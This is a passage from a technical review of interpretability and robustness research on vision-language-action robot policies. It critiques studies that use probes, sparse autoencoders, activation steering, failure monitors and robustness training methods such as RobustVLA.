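| Goal | 93.2 | 5.8 | 98.8 | 10 |
| Object | 87.6 | 31.6 | 98.8 | 60 |
| Spatial | 92.8 | 55.0 | 95.6 | 48 |

On the Goal suite, both policies do about as well as picking one of its ten tasks at random. GR00T N1.5's success rate there falls from 97% to 0% when the prompt is empty or wrong, but stays at 50 to 77% on the Object suite. OpenVLA-OFT succeeds every time on Object regardless of the prompt. Grant and colleagues conclude that four of the five VLAs give the instruction less weight than the image when the scene identifies the task. This broadly agrees with the wrong-instruction tests by Li and colleagues, though π0.5 still loses almost two-thirds of its success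 on Object.

The network retains information about the prompt either way. A linear probe on layer 17 of π0.5 identified the category of the prompt, such as empty or negated, with 99.3% accuracy. Xu's probes for mass showed why such accuracy is little evidence of what a policy uses.

Grant and colleagues make the stronger claim that π0.5 needs an object's name to start a task but doesn't use it to decide where to go. They changed the name in the instruction and found no significant difference in the hand's final position on any of three suites. The claim can't hold generally for the Goal suite, because π0.5 needs the instruction there to choose among the ten tasks. Other variation could also have hidden an effect.

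Separate experiments give better evidence about where the policy selects its task. The team replaced the instruction with meaningless filler and edited the backbone's activations while the policy still received live camera images. For each Goal task, they computed one direction from the average difference between activations under the true instruction and under the filler. Adding this direction to the activations at layer 2 of π0.5's backbone had a large effect.

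| Edit | Successes out of 150 |
|---|---|
| Filler words, no edit | 12 |
| Filler words plus the task's direction | 113 |
| Filler words plus a random direction | 6 |
| Filler words plus another task's direction | 2 |
| True instruction, no edit | 139 |

(The fourth row still counts success at the original task.)

Edits to the backbone also restored the chosen task in SmolVLA, X-VLA and GR00T. They had little effect on OpenVLA-OFT, which succeeded 8 times in 30 with an edit and 6 times without one. An early edit with live images can therefore determine which task π0.5 performs, while the later layers still compute a movement that succeeds. These tests included no competing instruction, so they don't show whether such an edit could override one.

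Injecting another task's activations into the action expert sends the arm to the wrong place, while injecting them into the backbone makes the arm stall. Grant and colleagues conclude that the backbone selects the goal and the expert encodes the motion. The filler-word results support the claim about the backbone well, but the stalling is weaker evidence because many kinds of damage could make an arm stop.

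The split is also incomplete. Linear probes identify the task with up to 76.4% accuracy from π0.5's backbone and 66.4% from the expert. The team also injected only the 20 of 1,024 expert dimensions that best distinguish tasks, and π0.5 still completed task B in every rollout on three of five pairs. They take this as evidence that goal and motion are separable within a layer. But injecting 15 dimensions linked to the commands had the same result, so the test may only show that changing 2% of a layer has little effect.

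### Would a policy that finds objects behave differently?

Suppose a policy perfectly estimates an object's position p from the camera image, and its last layers contain the movement f(p) that takes the hand there. A recording of those layers made during task A, when the object is at p_A, contains f(p_A). If software later replaces the live f(p_B) with this recording while the object is at p_B, the hand goes to p_A.

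A policy that ignored the image and used a remembered position m_A would contain f(m_A) in its last layers, and injecting those activations would send the hand to m_A. If the object was in its usual place during the recording, its actual position p_A equals m_A, so this policy would behave the same under injection as one that located the object from the image.

The matching-noise check makes this objection especially strong for π0.5. Overwriting the last two layers reproduced the recorded action exactly, so the live image no longer affected the commands. The UR10e arm was in effect playing back a recording and could not have followed the displaced object, however well the rest of the network had located it.

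The objection probably applies to OpenVLA-OFT as well. Its images and instruction go through a single stack of layers, and Grant and colleagues describe replacing a layer's full output. If they replaced it for every token, later layers received nothing from the live scene, even when they injected at the first layer.

Late layers can hold a position that the policy has read from an image. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) examined MolmoBot, a VLA with a separate action expert. It moved the target object across a work surface in simulation and trained linear probes on the backbone to recover the positions of the target and the hand. In houses that the probes had not been trained on, they explained 75% of the variation in the target's position and 92% of the variation in the hand's. The backbone receives no proprioception, so both positions had to come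 from the images. The action expert also carries both positions. Finding coordinates in an action expert is therefore not evidence that the policy memorised them.

The same work distinguishes edits that change a policy's estimate of its situation from edits that change its commands. When the researchers altered the wrist angle represented in layer 9 of the expert, the policy compensated by turning the wrist about 0.33 degrees the other way for each degree of the edit. An edit to layer 32, designed to change the gripper command, opened or closed the gripper directly. By this distinction, replacing π0.5's last two layers changes its commands and provides little evidence about where the policy estimates the object to be.

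It is also unclear whether the injected activations contain coordinates at all. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the motion could be tied to the scene rather than to the workspace, and that they did not shift the whole simulated world to check. A simpler possibility is that the activations contain only movements. A LIBERO command specifies a shift of the hand, not a destination, so replaying the same shifts from the same starting point leads to the same place. Starting the injected run with the hand 10 cm to one side would test this. If the arm also finished 10 cm to that side of its original endpoint, the activations would contain movements rather than workspace coordinates.

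Injection shows that the last expert layers of π0.5 are enough to determine the motion, that nothing after them uses the image to correct it, and that the effect depends on the recorded content. This could help diagnose faults, because an arm that moves to the wrong place without hesitating suggests a problem in or before these layers.

### From the last layers to the benchmark failures

Grant and colleagues also claim that π0.5 without injection fails on displaced objects because its expert runs a movement tied to the old position. They point out that π0.5 fails when LIBERO-PRO moves objects. Their account predicts this failure, but so does any other account in which the policy can't find the object.

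They also found that π0.5 failed on all 25 seeds in one consecutive block of a long task, although it succeeded on 23 and 20 seeds in the neighbouring blocks of 25. They attribute this to one bad arrangement of objects. X-VLA and SmolVLA also failed on all 25 seeds, while OpenVLA-OFT succeeded on 23. But consecutive random seeds do not normally produce similar layouts, so the failures could also come from a fault in that batch of tests. Publishing the object positions for each seed would settle this.

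One observation on the UR10e does favour their claim. After the injected recording ended, the arm repeated fragments of its trained tasks at the positions used in training. However, Grant and colleagues do not report how often this happened, and the arm had just failed a task, a situation its training data hardly covered.

Their paper also mentions a competing explanation by Huang and colleagues (2026), who saw a fine-tuned π0.5 fail on a real robot when objects moved and blamed changes in its visual encoder. Grant and colleagues reject this explanation because their probes can still decode the relevant information with over 99% accuracy. If they mean the prompt probe, its accuracy doesn't rule out the explanation, because the prompt is the same wherever the object is. To rule it out, a probe would have to recover the object's new position in the failed runs.

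They expect overrides to become less frequent as the fine-tuning data become more diverse. If the late-layer objection is right, the rate should stay near 100%, because a full replacement removes the live image from any policy. So far, they have varied only the number of demonstrations, and injection redirected π0.5 in 54 of 54 rollouts at each size (168, 512 and 1,693). A direct test of the method would be to vary the objects' positions widely in training, confirm that the policy finds displaced objects, and repeat the injection. An override rate near 100% would then show that the method cannot detect memorised positions.

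To explain the benchmark failures, researchers would have to examine runs that fail without injection. They could train probes on the backbone and on the expert to predict the target's position, using scenes with the target in many places, and then apply them to the LIBERO-PRO tasks that π0.5 fails.

| Cause of the failure | Position in the backbone | Position in the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Remembered motion | Follows the moved object | Stays at the training position |
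| Faulty vision | Wrong | Wrong in the same way |
| Faulty execution | Follows the moved object | Follows the moved object |

Only the first row would support Grant and colleagues' explanation. A probe cannot show that the policy uses a position, so the researchers would then have to correct the position in the expert, at a layer early enough for the rest of the network to compute a new movement. If the arm then reached the displaced object, and a random edit of the same size did not have this effect, a remembered position in the expert would have caused the failure.

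## How much can be learned by inspecting a policy's activations, and where does it stop?

Researchers can read information from a policy's activations, including the position of the hand, the phase of the task and signs that an attempt will fail. Editing activations has changed how high a robot lifts an object, how it grasps a mug and which of two objects it picks up. Explaining a particular failure is much harder. Naming what the activations represent takes judgement, and an edit that does nothing in one model can disable another. There is also little evidence that a warning signal learned under one set of conditions still works under another.

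### Training a sparse autoencoder

A linear probe finds only properties that a researcher has already thought of and labelled, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. An SAE is a second, much simpler network that rewrites a policy's activations as a combination of a few features, and researchers hope that each feature has a readable meaning. A single activation seldom has a readable meaning, because a network can use it to represent several concepts.

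Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, trained SAEs on OpenVLA and π0.5 in four steps.

1. They ran the policy 50 times on each LIBERO task and recorded the activation vector h of every token at one layer.
2. An encoder computes a score for each feature and sets all but the highest scores to zero, which leaves about 64 active features per vector: z = TopK(W_enc h + b_enc).
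3. A decoder rebuilds the vector from those features: ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖², with an extra term that revives features that never switch on.

Each feature has a direction, which is one column of W_dec. The rebuilt vector is a constant plus the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its score. The SAE for OpenVLA has 32,768 features for 4,096 activations, and the one for π0.5's backbone has 2,048 features for 2,048 activations.

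### How a feature gets a name

Training assigns each feature a number but doesn't identify what it represents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) named features by watching recordings. They compared a feature's activity with the video, searched the dataset for the ten episodes in which it was most active, and looked for an event that these episodes shared.

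Feature 1129 in layer 5 of π0.5's backbone activates when the robot grasps an object and again when it puts the object down. It activates twice in tasks with one object and four times in tasks with two, so "grasp/place" is a reasonable name for it. Swann and colleagues could interpret 95 of 120 features drawn at random from six sets.

Swann and colleagues note on their project page that a feature isn't guaranteed to correspond to a single human concept. To check the name they give a feature, they steer the feature and train several SAEs from different random starting points to see whether it reappears.

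A feature's name can be too narrow even when it has been checked well. Feature 128 is named "pre-grasp alignment" because it is active when the hand is above the target before a grasp. But it is also active after the robot puts the object down, if the arm returns to a vertical position. "Hand upright above the table" might describe it just as well.

### Features tied to one recording

A feature can be easy to interpret and still respond to only one scene. Swann and colleagues call a feature memorised if it stays active through most of an episode but appears in only one or a few episodes. They labelled 30 features by hand, half general and half memorised, and trained a classifier to sort the rest. The classifier uses how often a feature switches on per episode, the share of episodes in which it is active, how strong it is and how long it stays on.

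The classifier labelled 97.4% of the features in π0.5's backbone as memorised after fine-tuning on LIBERO, and 89.2% after fine-tuning on the larger and more varied DROID data. The share was 99.6% for an OpenVLA model trained on the Goal suite. Swann and colleagues conclude that varied data lead to more general features.

The trend is plausible, but the percentages depend heavily on the classifier. The team excluded ambiguous features from the 30 examples, so near-perfect accuracy on those examples is weak evidence of how well ambiguous features are classified. It also trained separate classifiers for LIBERO and DROID. With the published coefficients, a feature that switches on once in every episode, stays on for half of it and has a mean strength of 1 has a 46% probability of being general under the LIBERO classifier and 76% under the DROID one. The same behaviour would therefore count as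 memorised in one dataset and general in the other.

A memorised feature does not necessarily mean that the policy has memorised anything, because an SAE may reduce its error by reserving one feature for each scene. If an SAE trained on the original vision-language model produced just as many scene-specific features from the same images, robot training would not be the cause.

*Beyond Task Success* (2026) extends this approach to world action models. It trains SAEs on the models' representations of the current image, the imagined future and the action, adds three measures to the original four, and again trains a classifier on features that people have checked by hand. This allows a comparison of VLAs and world action models, but one that still depends on those human judgements.

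### Editing speed and height

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, changed a policy's motion without training an SAE. Each feed-forward neuron in the policy's backbone scales a fixed vector by its activation. The researchers compared these vectors with the model's vocabulary and named each neuron after the words its vector matched most closely. They then chose groups of 10 or 20 neurons whose names related to a concept such as "fast" or "slow", and held their activations at a fixed value throughout the run.

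On ten long LIBERO tasks, OpenVLA's hand moved 27.7% further on average with the "fast" groups than with the "slow" ones. Häon and colleagues call the effect consistent, but their standardised effect sizes range from −0.09 to 1.42, so at least one setting apparently didn't show it. In a second test, the "up" groups moved the hand most when the team edited all layers and hardly at all when it edited only the early ones. They report this movement along the Y axis, but vertical movement in LIBERO is normally along Z, so it is unclear whether the test measured height.

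Swann and colleagues instead added a feature's direction v to the activations of every token at each step, in an amount α:

y′ = y + αv

Adding feature 128 made the robot approach the object and hover above it without picking it up. Adding feature 1902, which is normally active while the robot carries an object, made it skip the grasp and go straight to the destination, and in one run it pushed the basket out of the way. The team tried each feature on three tasks, and the behaviour matched the feature's name in both cases. Both features therefore affect the robot's motion, but adding either one made the policy worse at its task.

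According to Grant and colleagues, Swann and colleagues also steered which object π0.5 chose when controlling a DROID robot. The prompt was empty, so the steering did not have to override an instruction.

### Controlling the grasp and the choice of object

Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) made more useful edits in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*. They first trained linear probes on OpenVLA, π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 to read the robot's state and next command. The probes recovered the hand's position with an R² of 0.81 or more in every model. This is unsurprising for most of the models, which receive the position as an input, but OpenVLA has to infer it from a single image. Commands were harder to read than states, especially on real-robot data.

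They then used the same probes to steer. Suppose a probe with weights w predicts that the robot will lift an object by 0.15 m, but the user wants at most 0.10 m. The smallest change to the activations that brings the prediction down to the limit is

u = (0.10 − 0.15) w / ‖w‖²

because w · u is then exactly −0.05. If the prediction is already within the limit, the controller changes nothing. The calculation adds about 1% to the computing time.

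The method kept π0.5's lifts within the required range much more often, with little loss of success. Clipping the commands also worked well, so enforcing a height limit does not require access to activations. The method is more useful for preferences that are hard to write as a limit on the commands. The table gives the percentage of runs with the preferred behaviour, from 100 simulated runs for the bottle and 50 real-robot runs for each of the others.

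| Preferred behaviour | No edit | Changed prompt | Häon and colleagues' method | Probe-based control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a bottle by its base | 28 | 40 | 3 | 73 |
| Hold a full mug by its handle | 14 | 46 | 38 | 74 |
| Pick a banana, not a fork, for a blender | 52 | 40 | 64 | 100 |
| Pick a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48 | 62 | 94 | 100 |

The gains over the unedited policy are far too large to be chance, though 50 successes in 50 runs are still consistent with a true success rate as low as 93%. The method guarantees only that the probe's prediction falls within the chosen range. The robot may behave differently from that prediction, and Buurmeijer and colleagues stress that their method does not guarantee safety.

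The probes were also trained on 50 ordinary runs of the policy, and π0.5 already showed both behaviours in each of these tasks, although only about seven of the 50 runs in the mug task had a handle grasp. The edit makes an existing behaviour more common rather than teaching the robot a new one.

### Features and events in the task

Jin and colleagues tried to find important features without naming them first. Their software reduces the path of the robot's hand in each run to about four to seven key points which, joined by straight lines, stay close to the real path. These points often fall at moments such as a grasp or a release. The software groups moments with similar images, robot states and progress, and keeps the groups that occur in at least half of a task's runs. It then looks for features that spike or switch on or off at these moments.

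To test whether the features matter, the team set one at a time to zero. If z′ is the list of features after this change, the edited vector is

h′ = h + Dec(z′) − Dec(z)

where Dec is the decoder. This leaves everything else in h alone, including whatever the SAE failed to capture. The table shows the average success rate (%) after removing a feature.

| Place of the edit | No edit | Event-related feature | Generally most active feature | Random feature |
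|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68.0 | 48.8 | 63.5 | 68.7 |
| π0.5 backbone, layer 11 | 96.8 | 94.2 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 0 | 96.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 95.7 |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 5 | 96.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 73.0 |

In OpenVLA, timing clearly helps to find features that matter, since removing event-related features does more harm than removing more active ones. In π0.5's action expert, removing almost any strongly active feature stops the robot from succeeding. This may be partly because removing a strong feature changes the activations more than removing a weak one. Jin and colleagues interpret these failures as general sensitivity rather than evidence that the features encode particular events.

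In both OpenVLA and the action expert, removing features chosen for one task lowered success on other tasks almost as much as on that task, so the features are not task-specific either.

Gentler edits can change how the robot moves while it still completes the task. Multiplying one expert feature by 1.5 made the robot lift the bowl 6.1 cm higher on average in one task, and editing another feature made it lift the bowl 7.2 cm higher in a second task. All 50 of these runs succeeded. Jin and colleagues tried six features per task, and one of the two that worked came from the random group, so finding it did not require the event ranking.

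### Actions have no readable vocabulary

In a language model, a researcher can check which words a feature makes more likely. If they are "Paris", "Berlin" and "Rome", the feature probably has to do with capitals. A VLA's output gives no such clue. Each of OpenVLA's output tokens stands for one of 256 ranges of a number, and making one range more likely might move the hand slightly to the left. A researcher can tell whether that movement serves to reach, avoid or release an object only after many more commands. π0.5's action expert produces continuous numbers and has no output vocabulary.

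Häon and colleagues' method partly avoids this problem because the backbone keeps many words from its earlier training. In π0, they found recognisable patterns in neurons' top-ranked words about as often as in the original vision-language model. They used a lenient standard, counting a pattern if at least four of a neuron's top 30 words had something in common. A neuron named "slow" may affect other things besides speed.

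Jin and colleagues describe events instead of words, but they identify these events only from the path of the hand. The method would miss an object slipping from the gripper while the arm follows its usual path, or a switch to another object if the path stayed the same. Software can write captions for the groups of events, but the meaning of individual features remains unclear.

### A good reconstruction can still stop the robot

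A sparse autoencoder (SAE) for layer 16 of OpenVLA reproduced 99.9% of the variance in the activations. But when Jin and colleagues replaced the activations with the SAE's reconstructions, the policy's success rate fell from 68.0% to zero. When they did the same at the last layer, where fewer calculations remain, the policy succeeded in 34.8% of runs.

Small errors can push OpenVLA's output into a neighbouring range, and the changed commands then affect every later image. In most failed runs, the arm almost stopped, so the next image looked the same and the policy repeated the same tiny commands. π0.5 kept a success rate of at least 95% at every layer tested.

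Even π0.5 fails if the SAE loses information the policy needs. In Grant and colleagues' tests, its success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3% when they averaged the activations over the 50 action tokens before passing them through the SAE. R² still stayed above 0.95, probably because it measured how well the SAE reproduced the average. If two tokens have the values 1 and −1, their average is 0, and an SAE can reproduce 0 perfectly even though the difference between the tokens is lost. After averaging, every position in the action chunk receives the same vector, so the policy can no longer distinguish the approach from the grasp.

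Other policies respond differently to averaging (success in %).

| Policy | Tokens kept separate | Tokens averaged |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 81 | 3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 80 | 7 |
| X-VLA | 51 | 80 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 80 | 83 |
| SmolVLA | 67 | 66 |

OpenVLA-OFT no longer collapsed when Grant and colleagues added the reconstruction to the original activations as a correction instead of replacing them. They say the same of X-VLA and GR00T, although the scores show no collapse for either. A low score after averaging can reflect the editing method as much as the policy, and only full attempts at a task reveal the problem.

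### Removing one feature often changes nothing

Grant and colleagues trained more than 520 sparse autoencoders and found features for 79 concepts, such as particular objects, motions and places. Removing one of these features had no effect in 28% to 92% of concept-task pairs, depending on the model and layer.

Several features may carry the same information. If two features both indicate that the gripper holds a bowl, the policy may still work when one of them is removed. But it would also still work if it never used that information, and telling these two explanations apart would require removing whole groups of features. Removing a group changes more of the network, however, which makes it harder to tell which feature mattered.

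A larger effect from removing a feature is not necessarily more informative. In most layers of π0.5's action expert and the corresponding part of GR00T, at least 40% of single-feature removals cut success by 50 percentage points or more. If removing a "bowl" feature also causes failures on tasks without a bowl, the name explains little about what the feature does.

### The object or its usual place?

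If the bowl was always near the left edge of the table in the demonstrations, a feature that responds to the bowl and one that responds to that spot will be active at the same moments and have the same images as their strongest examples, so those examples do not show which of the two a feature represents. Steering the feature does not show this either, because the arm reaches towards the left edge in both cases.

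Grant and colleagues search for concepts by comparing tasks that contain an object with tasks that do not. In LIBERO, such tasks can also differ in furniture, positions and movements, so a feature that scores high for "bowl" may be responding to one of these instead. They argue that every learned feature combines object and location. This is a serious problem for LIBERO, but it does not necessarily apply to data in which the objects change places.

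The same question applies to the 50 correct choices of a banana reported by Buurmeijer and colleagues. The paper does not report whether the banana and the fork switched places between runs. If they did not, the edit might have steered the robot toward one side rather than toward the banana. Repeating the edit with the two objects swapped would show which it did.

Jin and colleagues separated colour from position in a small test on a real robot. They asked π0.5 to approach red or yellow chips and balanced the layouts so that neither colour had a fixed place. Weakening selected features in the last layer of the action expert left the hand further from the requested chips, but it did not give reliable control over which colour the robot approached. With position ruled out as a cue, the evidence for a controllable object feature is therefore weaker than the blender test suggests.

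### Edits that do not carry over to other models

A technique that works on one policy may need to be reworked for another. Häon and colleagues developed their method on OpenVLA and π0-FAST. When Buurmeijer and colleagues used it to steer how π0.5 grasped a bottle, it lowered the rate of the preferred grasp from 28% to 3%. It also never enforced a minimum lift, although it met an upper limit in about 74% of runs.

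The policies also differ in how much damage they tolerate. X-VLA fails every time the output of any one layer is set to zero, while SmolVLA still succeeds in 19% to 77% of runs, depending on the suite, when a layer of its action expert is zeroed. An edit of the same strength therefore harms one policy more than the other, so comparing raw success rates after an edit can make one policy's features look more important than another's.

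### Edits feed back through the robot's motion

Researchers can keep a language model's text fixed and study how an edit to its activations changes the next word. But in a robot, as Jeong and colleagues describe, activations influence actions, actions change the physical state, and the new state shapes the next activations. After a few steps, an edited run and an ordinary run receive different images, so a difference between their activations may come from the edit or from the changed scene.

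This loop can enlarge an error, as in OpenVLA's stalls, or reduce it. If an edit pushes the hand to the left, the policy may detect the displacement and move the hand back. Swann and colleagues found that π0.5's actions usually still served some sensible goal even under strong steering. A weak final effect therefore doesn't prove that the edited feature was unimportant.

It also makes edits hard to tune. When Jin and colleagues gradually weakened features in π0.5's action expert, the success rate fell from almost normal to almost zero over a narrow range of edit strengths. They limited edit strength on the real robot because a slightly stronger edit could cause large, unstable movements. A fair test would start from the same state with and without the edit, apply it at a single moment, compare the next commands, and then let the robot keep running to show the later effects.

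### Signs of coming success

A monitor is useful if it warns of a failure early enough for the robot to stop or ask for help, even if it cannot explain the failure. Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, trained probes to predict success from frozen policies. They compared pairs of moments from the same task and time step, so that a probe could not score well just by recognising an easy task or a late stage. Probes on π0.5 still ordered about 92% of pairs correctly, while probes trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance.

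The probes also worked on features from DINOv2 and CLIP, two general image models. Much of the signal may therefore come from what is visible in the camera images, such as a gripper closing beside an object, and a monitor might need only those images. One reason to use the policy's activations anyway is that the probes in *Progress Probes P²* (2026) detected progress and failure better from a VLA's activations than from those of a vision-language model without the robot training.

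Zhang and colleagues then used their probe to choose between several action sequences proposed by π0.5. The success rate for pushing a plate rose from 26.7% with the policy's usual choice to 44.3%. One other task, with a wine rack, also improved, but some tasks did not, and sampling several action sequences takes more computing time. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* uses the difference between successful and failed runs more directly, by steering activations towards directions that matter for success.

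### Has inspection predicted failures under new conditions?

Researchers usually score a monitor by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen moment from a failing run gets a higher alarm score than one from a successful run. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. On real-robot tasks that were new to the probe, *Progress Probes P²* reports values from 0.60 to 0.94. When the training data covered all the tasks, they ranged from 0.26 to 0.92. A value of 0.26 means the alarm score was usually higher in successful runs, so using this monitor on that task would have been worse than having none.

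These results show that a probe can sometimes warn of failure in an unfamiliar task, which is a different test from a familiar task under new lighting or with a moved camera. Yang and Mokalla, in *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models*, predict π0.5's failures on LIBERO from its attention and from probes on the action expert. Their measures summarise an entire episode, so even a good prediction may come too late to prevent the failure.

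Early results for OpenVLA suggest that a probe still ranks risky moments better than chance when the camera starts to shake. However, it is less accurate and raises several false alarms in an ordinary successful run. This is promising, but the probe is still far from being a monitor that works across the changes in LIBERO-Plus or LIBERO-MOR.

False alarms are a serious obstacle even for a monitor with a good AUROC. Suppose a monitor checks π0.5 each time it computes ten new commands and wrongly raises an alarm in 1% of checks. A 280-step attempt has 28 checks. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a successful attempt would be 1 − 0.99²⁸, or about 25%. With a clean success rate of 97%, 100 attempts would include about 24 successes with a false alarm and only three failures. Even if the monitor caught all three failures, almost nine in ten of the attempts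 it flagged would be successes.

A perturbation can make this worse by shifting the activations of every run, including successful ones. The probe might still rank failures above successes, keeping the AUROC high, while nearly every score crosses the old alarm threshold. A convincing test would set the threshold on clean runs and keep it unchanged for perturbed runs, such as those with a moved camera. It would measure how many failures the monitor caught, how many seconds of warning it gave and how often it interrupted a successful run. It should also include a monitor that uses only the camera images, to show what the activations add.

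### Would a written plan be easier to inspect?

Some policies write a plan or reasoning before they produce commands. People can read "pick up the blue cup" without training an SAE, and a plan that names the wrong cup would reveal a misunderstanding. But the text explains the robot's motion only if the commands depend on it.

It is worth checking whether a policy follows its plan, because it can learn to ignore the plan if each training scene comes with only one, just as OpenVLA-OFT ignores the instruction on LIBERO's Object suite. π0.5 can also disregard what words mean. When Grant and colleagues told it not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 runs.

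The swapped-instruction test also works for a written plan. A researcher could change "blue cup" to "red cup" in the plan alone and see which cup the arm goes to.

Even a written plan that does drive the action leaves out many details of the movement. Many of the real-robot failures described earlier came from a grasp that missed by less than a centimetre. "Pick up the sponge" is the right plan whether the gripper closes on the sponge or beside it. A written plan could help people find errors in the choice of object or the order of steps, but they would still need other evidence to find errors in the movement.

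Policies that control a robot by writing computer code are a special case. Häon and colleagues cite Gemini Robotics, a Google DeepMind model that can do this. Because the robot executes the program, an engineer can read the commands that caused a movement and run them again. The engineer still can't see why the model wrote that program.

### What outsiders can examine in a closed policy

All the activation studies above use policies with open weights. Probes and SAEs require recording the network's activations, and steering requires changing them while the robot runs. Someone who can only send images to a company's server and receive robot commands can do neither.

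A tester who can't see a policy's activations can still learn a lot from its behaviour. They can leave the instruction blank, ask for a different object in the same scene, hide one camera image or move the target. If the policy returns different commands when given the same input repeatedly, their spread might also be a rough measure of its uncertainty. These tests could show that a policy goes to an object's old position, but not whether the error arose in its vision or its action expert.

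Findings from open models are a poor substitute for this access, because even the open models respond very differently to the same edits. Knowing a model's name is not enough either, because a company may deploy a version that it has trained further.

A developer could allow some inspection without releasing the weights. It could run an outsider's probe on its own computers and return only the scores, or let an evaluator choose the test scenes and check the developer's failure alarms against recordings of the robot's runs. The evaluator would still have to trust that the developer ran the agreed version of the policy.

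## Which remedies improve robustness, and against which changes?

Each remedy works mainly against the kind of change it was built for. Training on many camera positions makes a policy far less sensitive to a moved camera, and training on deliberately harmful errors helps most against corrupted images. Correcting the robot's commands during the run can make up for a weak or loaded arm if the change is steady. No method below handles all of these changes.

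### More varied training data

The simplest remedy is to train the policy on more varied data. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, measured how much this helps when the camera moves. They fine-tuned several copies of π0.5 on different data and tested each on LIBERO-Plus's camera changes. They hid the wrist camera's image in training and testing, because LIBERO-Plus does not change that camera and the policy could otherwise have relied on it. Their success rates (in %) are therefore not comparable with the LIBERO-Plus results above.

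| Training data | Original camera | Moved camera |
|---|---|---|
| Original camera only | 91.1 | 16.8 |
| LIBERO-Plus's released camera data | 78.7 | 74.7 |
| Every moment seen from the original and from a moved camera | 93.6 | 79.8 |

Training on varied views alone adds about 60 points. The training cameras came from the same range of positions as the test cameras, so the table shows results when the training data already covers the likely positions. Training on LIBERO-Plus's data lowered the score with the original camera by 12 points, while training on the paired views did not lower it, perhaps because half of the paired images still come from the original camera.

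More varied training data does not improve success on every task suite. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think*, compared OpenVLA-OFT with a version fine-tuned on LIBERO-Plus, testing both on a different set of new camera positions. Average success rose from 50.3% to 65.2%. It rose from 15.7% to 72.4% on the Object suite but fell from 90.0% to 67.1% on the Spatial suite.

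Training on random changes can leave a model's average success rate unchanged. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model Against Multi-Modal Perturbations*, trained a copy of π0 on randomly selected changes to its inputs. Across their 17 perturbations, this copy and the ordinary π0 both averaged about 62%. The training raised success with dead pixels from 20.8% to 54.5%, but lowered it from 79.2% to 56.7% with garbled instructions and from 93.1% to 80.8% with irrelevant objects on the table. Guo and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to a few easy perturbations.

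More demonstrations of the same task also help. On a real arm, π0 succeeded in 37.5% of perturbed attempts at one task after 25 demonstrations, 60.0% after 50 and 65.0% after 100. Each figure seems to come from 40 attempts, so the gain from 50 to 100 demonstrations could be due to chance.

### Training on the most harmful errors

RobustVLA, the training method that Guo and colleagues propose, keeps the ordinary flow-matching loss and adds two terms.

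The first term alters the commands, using three gradient steps to find the small error δ, with no component larger than 0.03, that raises the loss most when added to the demonstrated action chunk. The network then trains on both the altered chunk and the original. The second term alters the inputs. The network receives a perturbed image or instruction and has to produce the original action, because the perturbation does not change what the robot should do.

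There are many possible input perturbations, and some are much easier to learn than others. At each training step, RobustVLA picks the perturbation i with the highest value of

rᵢ + √(ln n / nᵢ)

where rᵢ measures how much the perturbation raises the loss, n is the number of steps so far and nᵢ is how often the software has already picked i. The first part favours harmful perturbations, and the square root gives neglected ones another try. Without this rule, the average success rate is 69.3% instead of 76.6%.

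The table shows mean success in %, with the number of perturbations in brackets.

| What changes | π0 | π0 with RobustVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Observation (6) | 62.6 | 90.0 |
| Action (5) | 44.5 | 53.3 |
| Instruction (3) | 80.9 | 88.5 |
| Environment (3) | 74.8 | 76.9 |
| All (17) | 62.6 | 76.6 |

The paper's headline gains of 12.6 points on π0 and 10.4 on OpenVLA are over the image-editing method BYOVLA. Compared with the original models, the gains are 14.0 and 13.2 points.

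Nearly half of RobustVLA's gain on π0 comes from two of the 17 perturbations. Success rises from 20.8% to 93.8% with dead pixels and from 51.4% to 93.8% with random pixel noise. The same two account for nearly half of its gain on OpenVLA. RobustVLA's training probably included both, because Guo and colleagues single out external force as absent from training. Under external force, success rises only from 37.1% to 40.8%.

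A constant command error of 0.03 is no larger than the errors used in training, yet it reduces success to 42.3%. One likely reason is that RobustVLA alters the recorded commands but not the recorded situations, so the training data don't show where an arm ends up after drifting for several seconds. The image tests rotate and shift the flat picture, but none of the 17 perturbations includes the change in perspective caused by moving a real camera.

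RobustVLA's advantage over π0 was much larger on a real robot than in simulation. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned both policies on a Fairino FR5 arm with 25 demonstrations for each of four tasks, such as putting bread on a plate. They then added a neon light and stray objects, disturbed the motor calibration and the communication with the arm, corrupted the images, and passed spoken instructions through a speech recogniser. Under these perturbations, RobustVLA beat π0 by 65.6 percentage points, or 105 more successes in 160 attempts. Without perturbations, both succeeded every time.

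Guo and colleagues attribute the size of the gap to the small dataset, which an ordinary policy easily overfits. The test with more demonstrations supports this. On the task where π0 improved from 37.5% to 65.0%, RobustVLA scored 92.5%, 92.5% and 95.0%, so it did better with 25 demonstrations than π0 did with 100.

### Making two camera views agree

Huang and colleagues add a penalty for producing different commands from two pictures of the same moment, which training on varied views does not directly penalise. They reset the simulator to recorded moments from LIBERO's demonstrations and render each one from the original camera and from a moved one, which gives 338,575 pairs. Both images in a pair share the same demonstrated action.

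Let u be the direction that flow matching should predict, v₀ the prediction from the original view and vₚ the prediction from the moved view. The loss is

½(‖v₀ − u‖² + ‖vₚ − u‖²) + λ‖vₚ − v₀‖²

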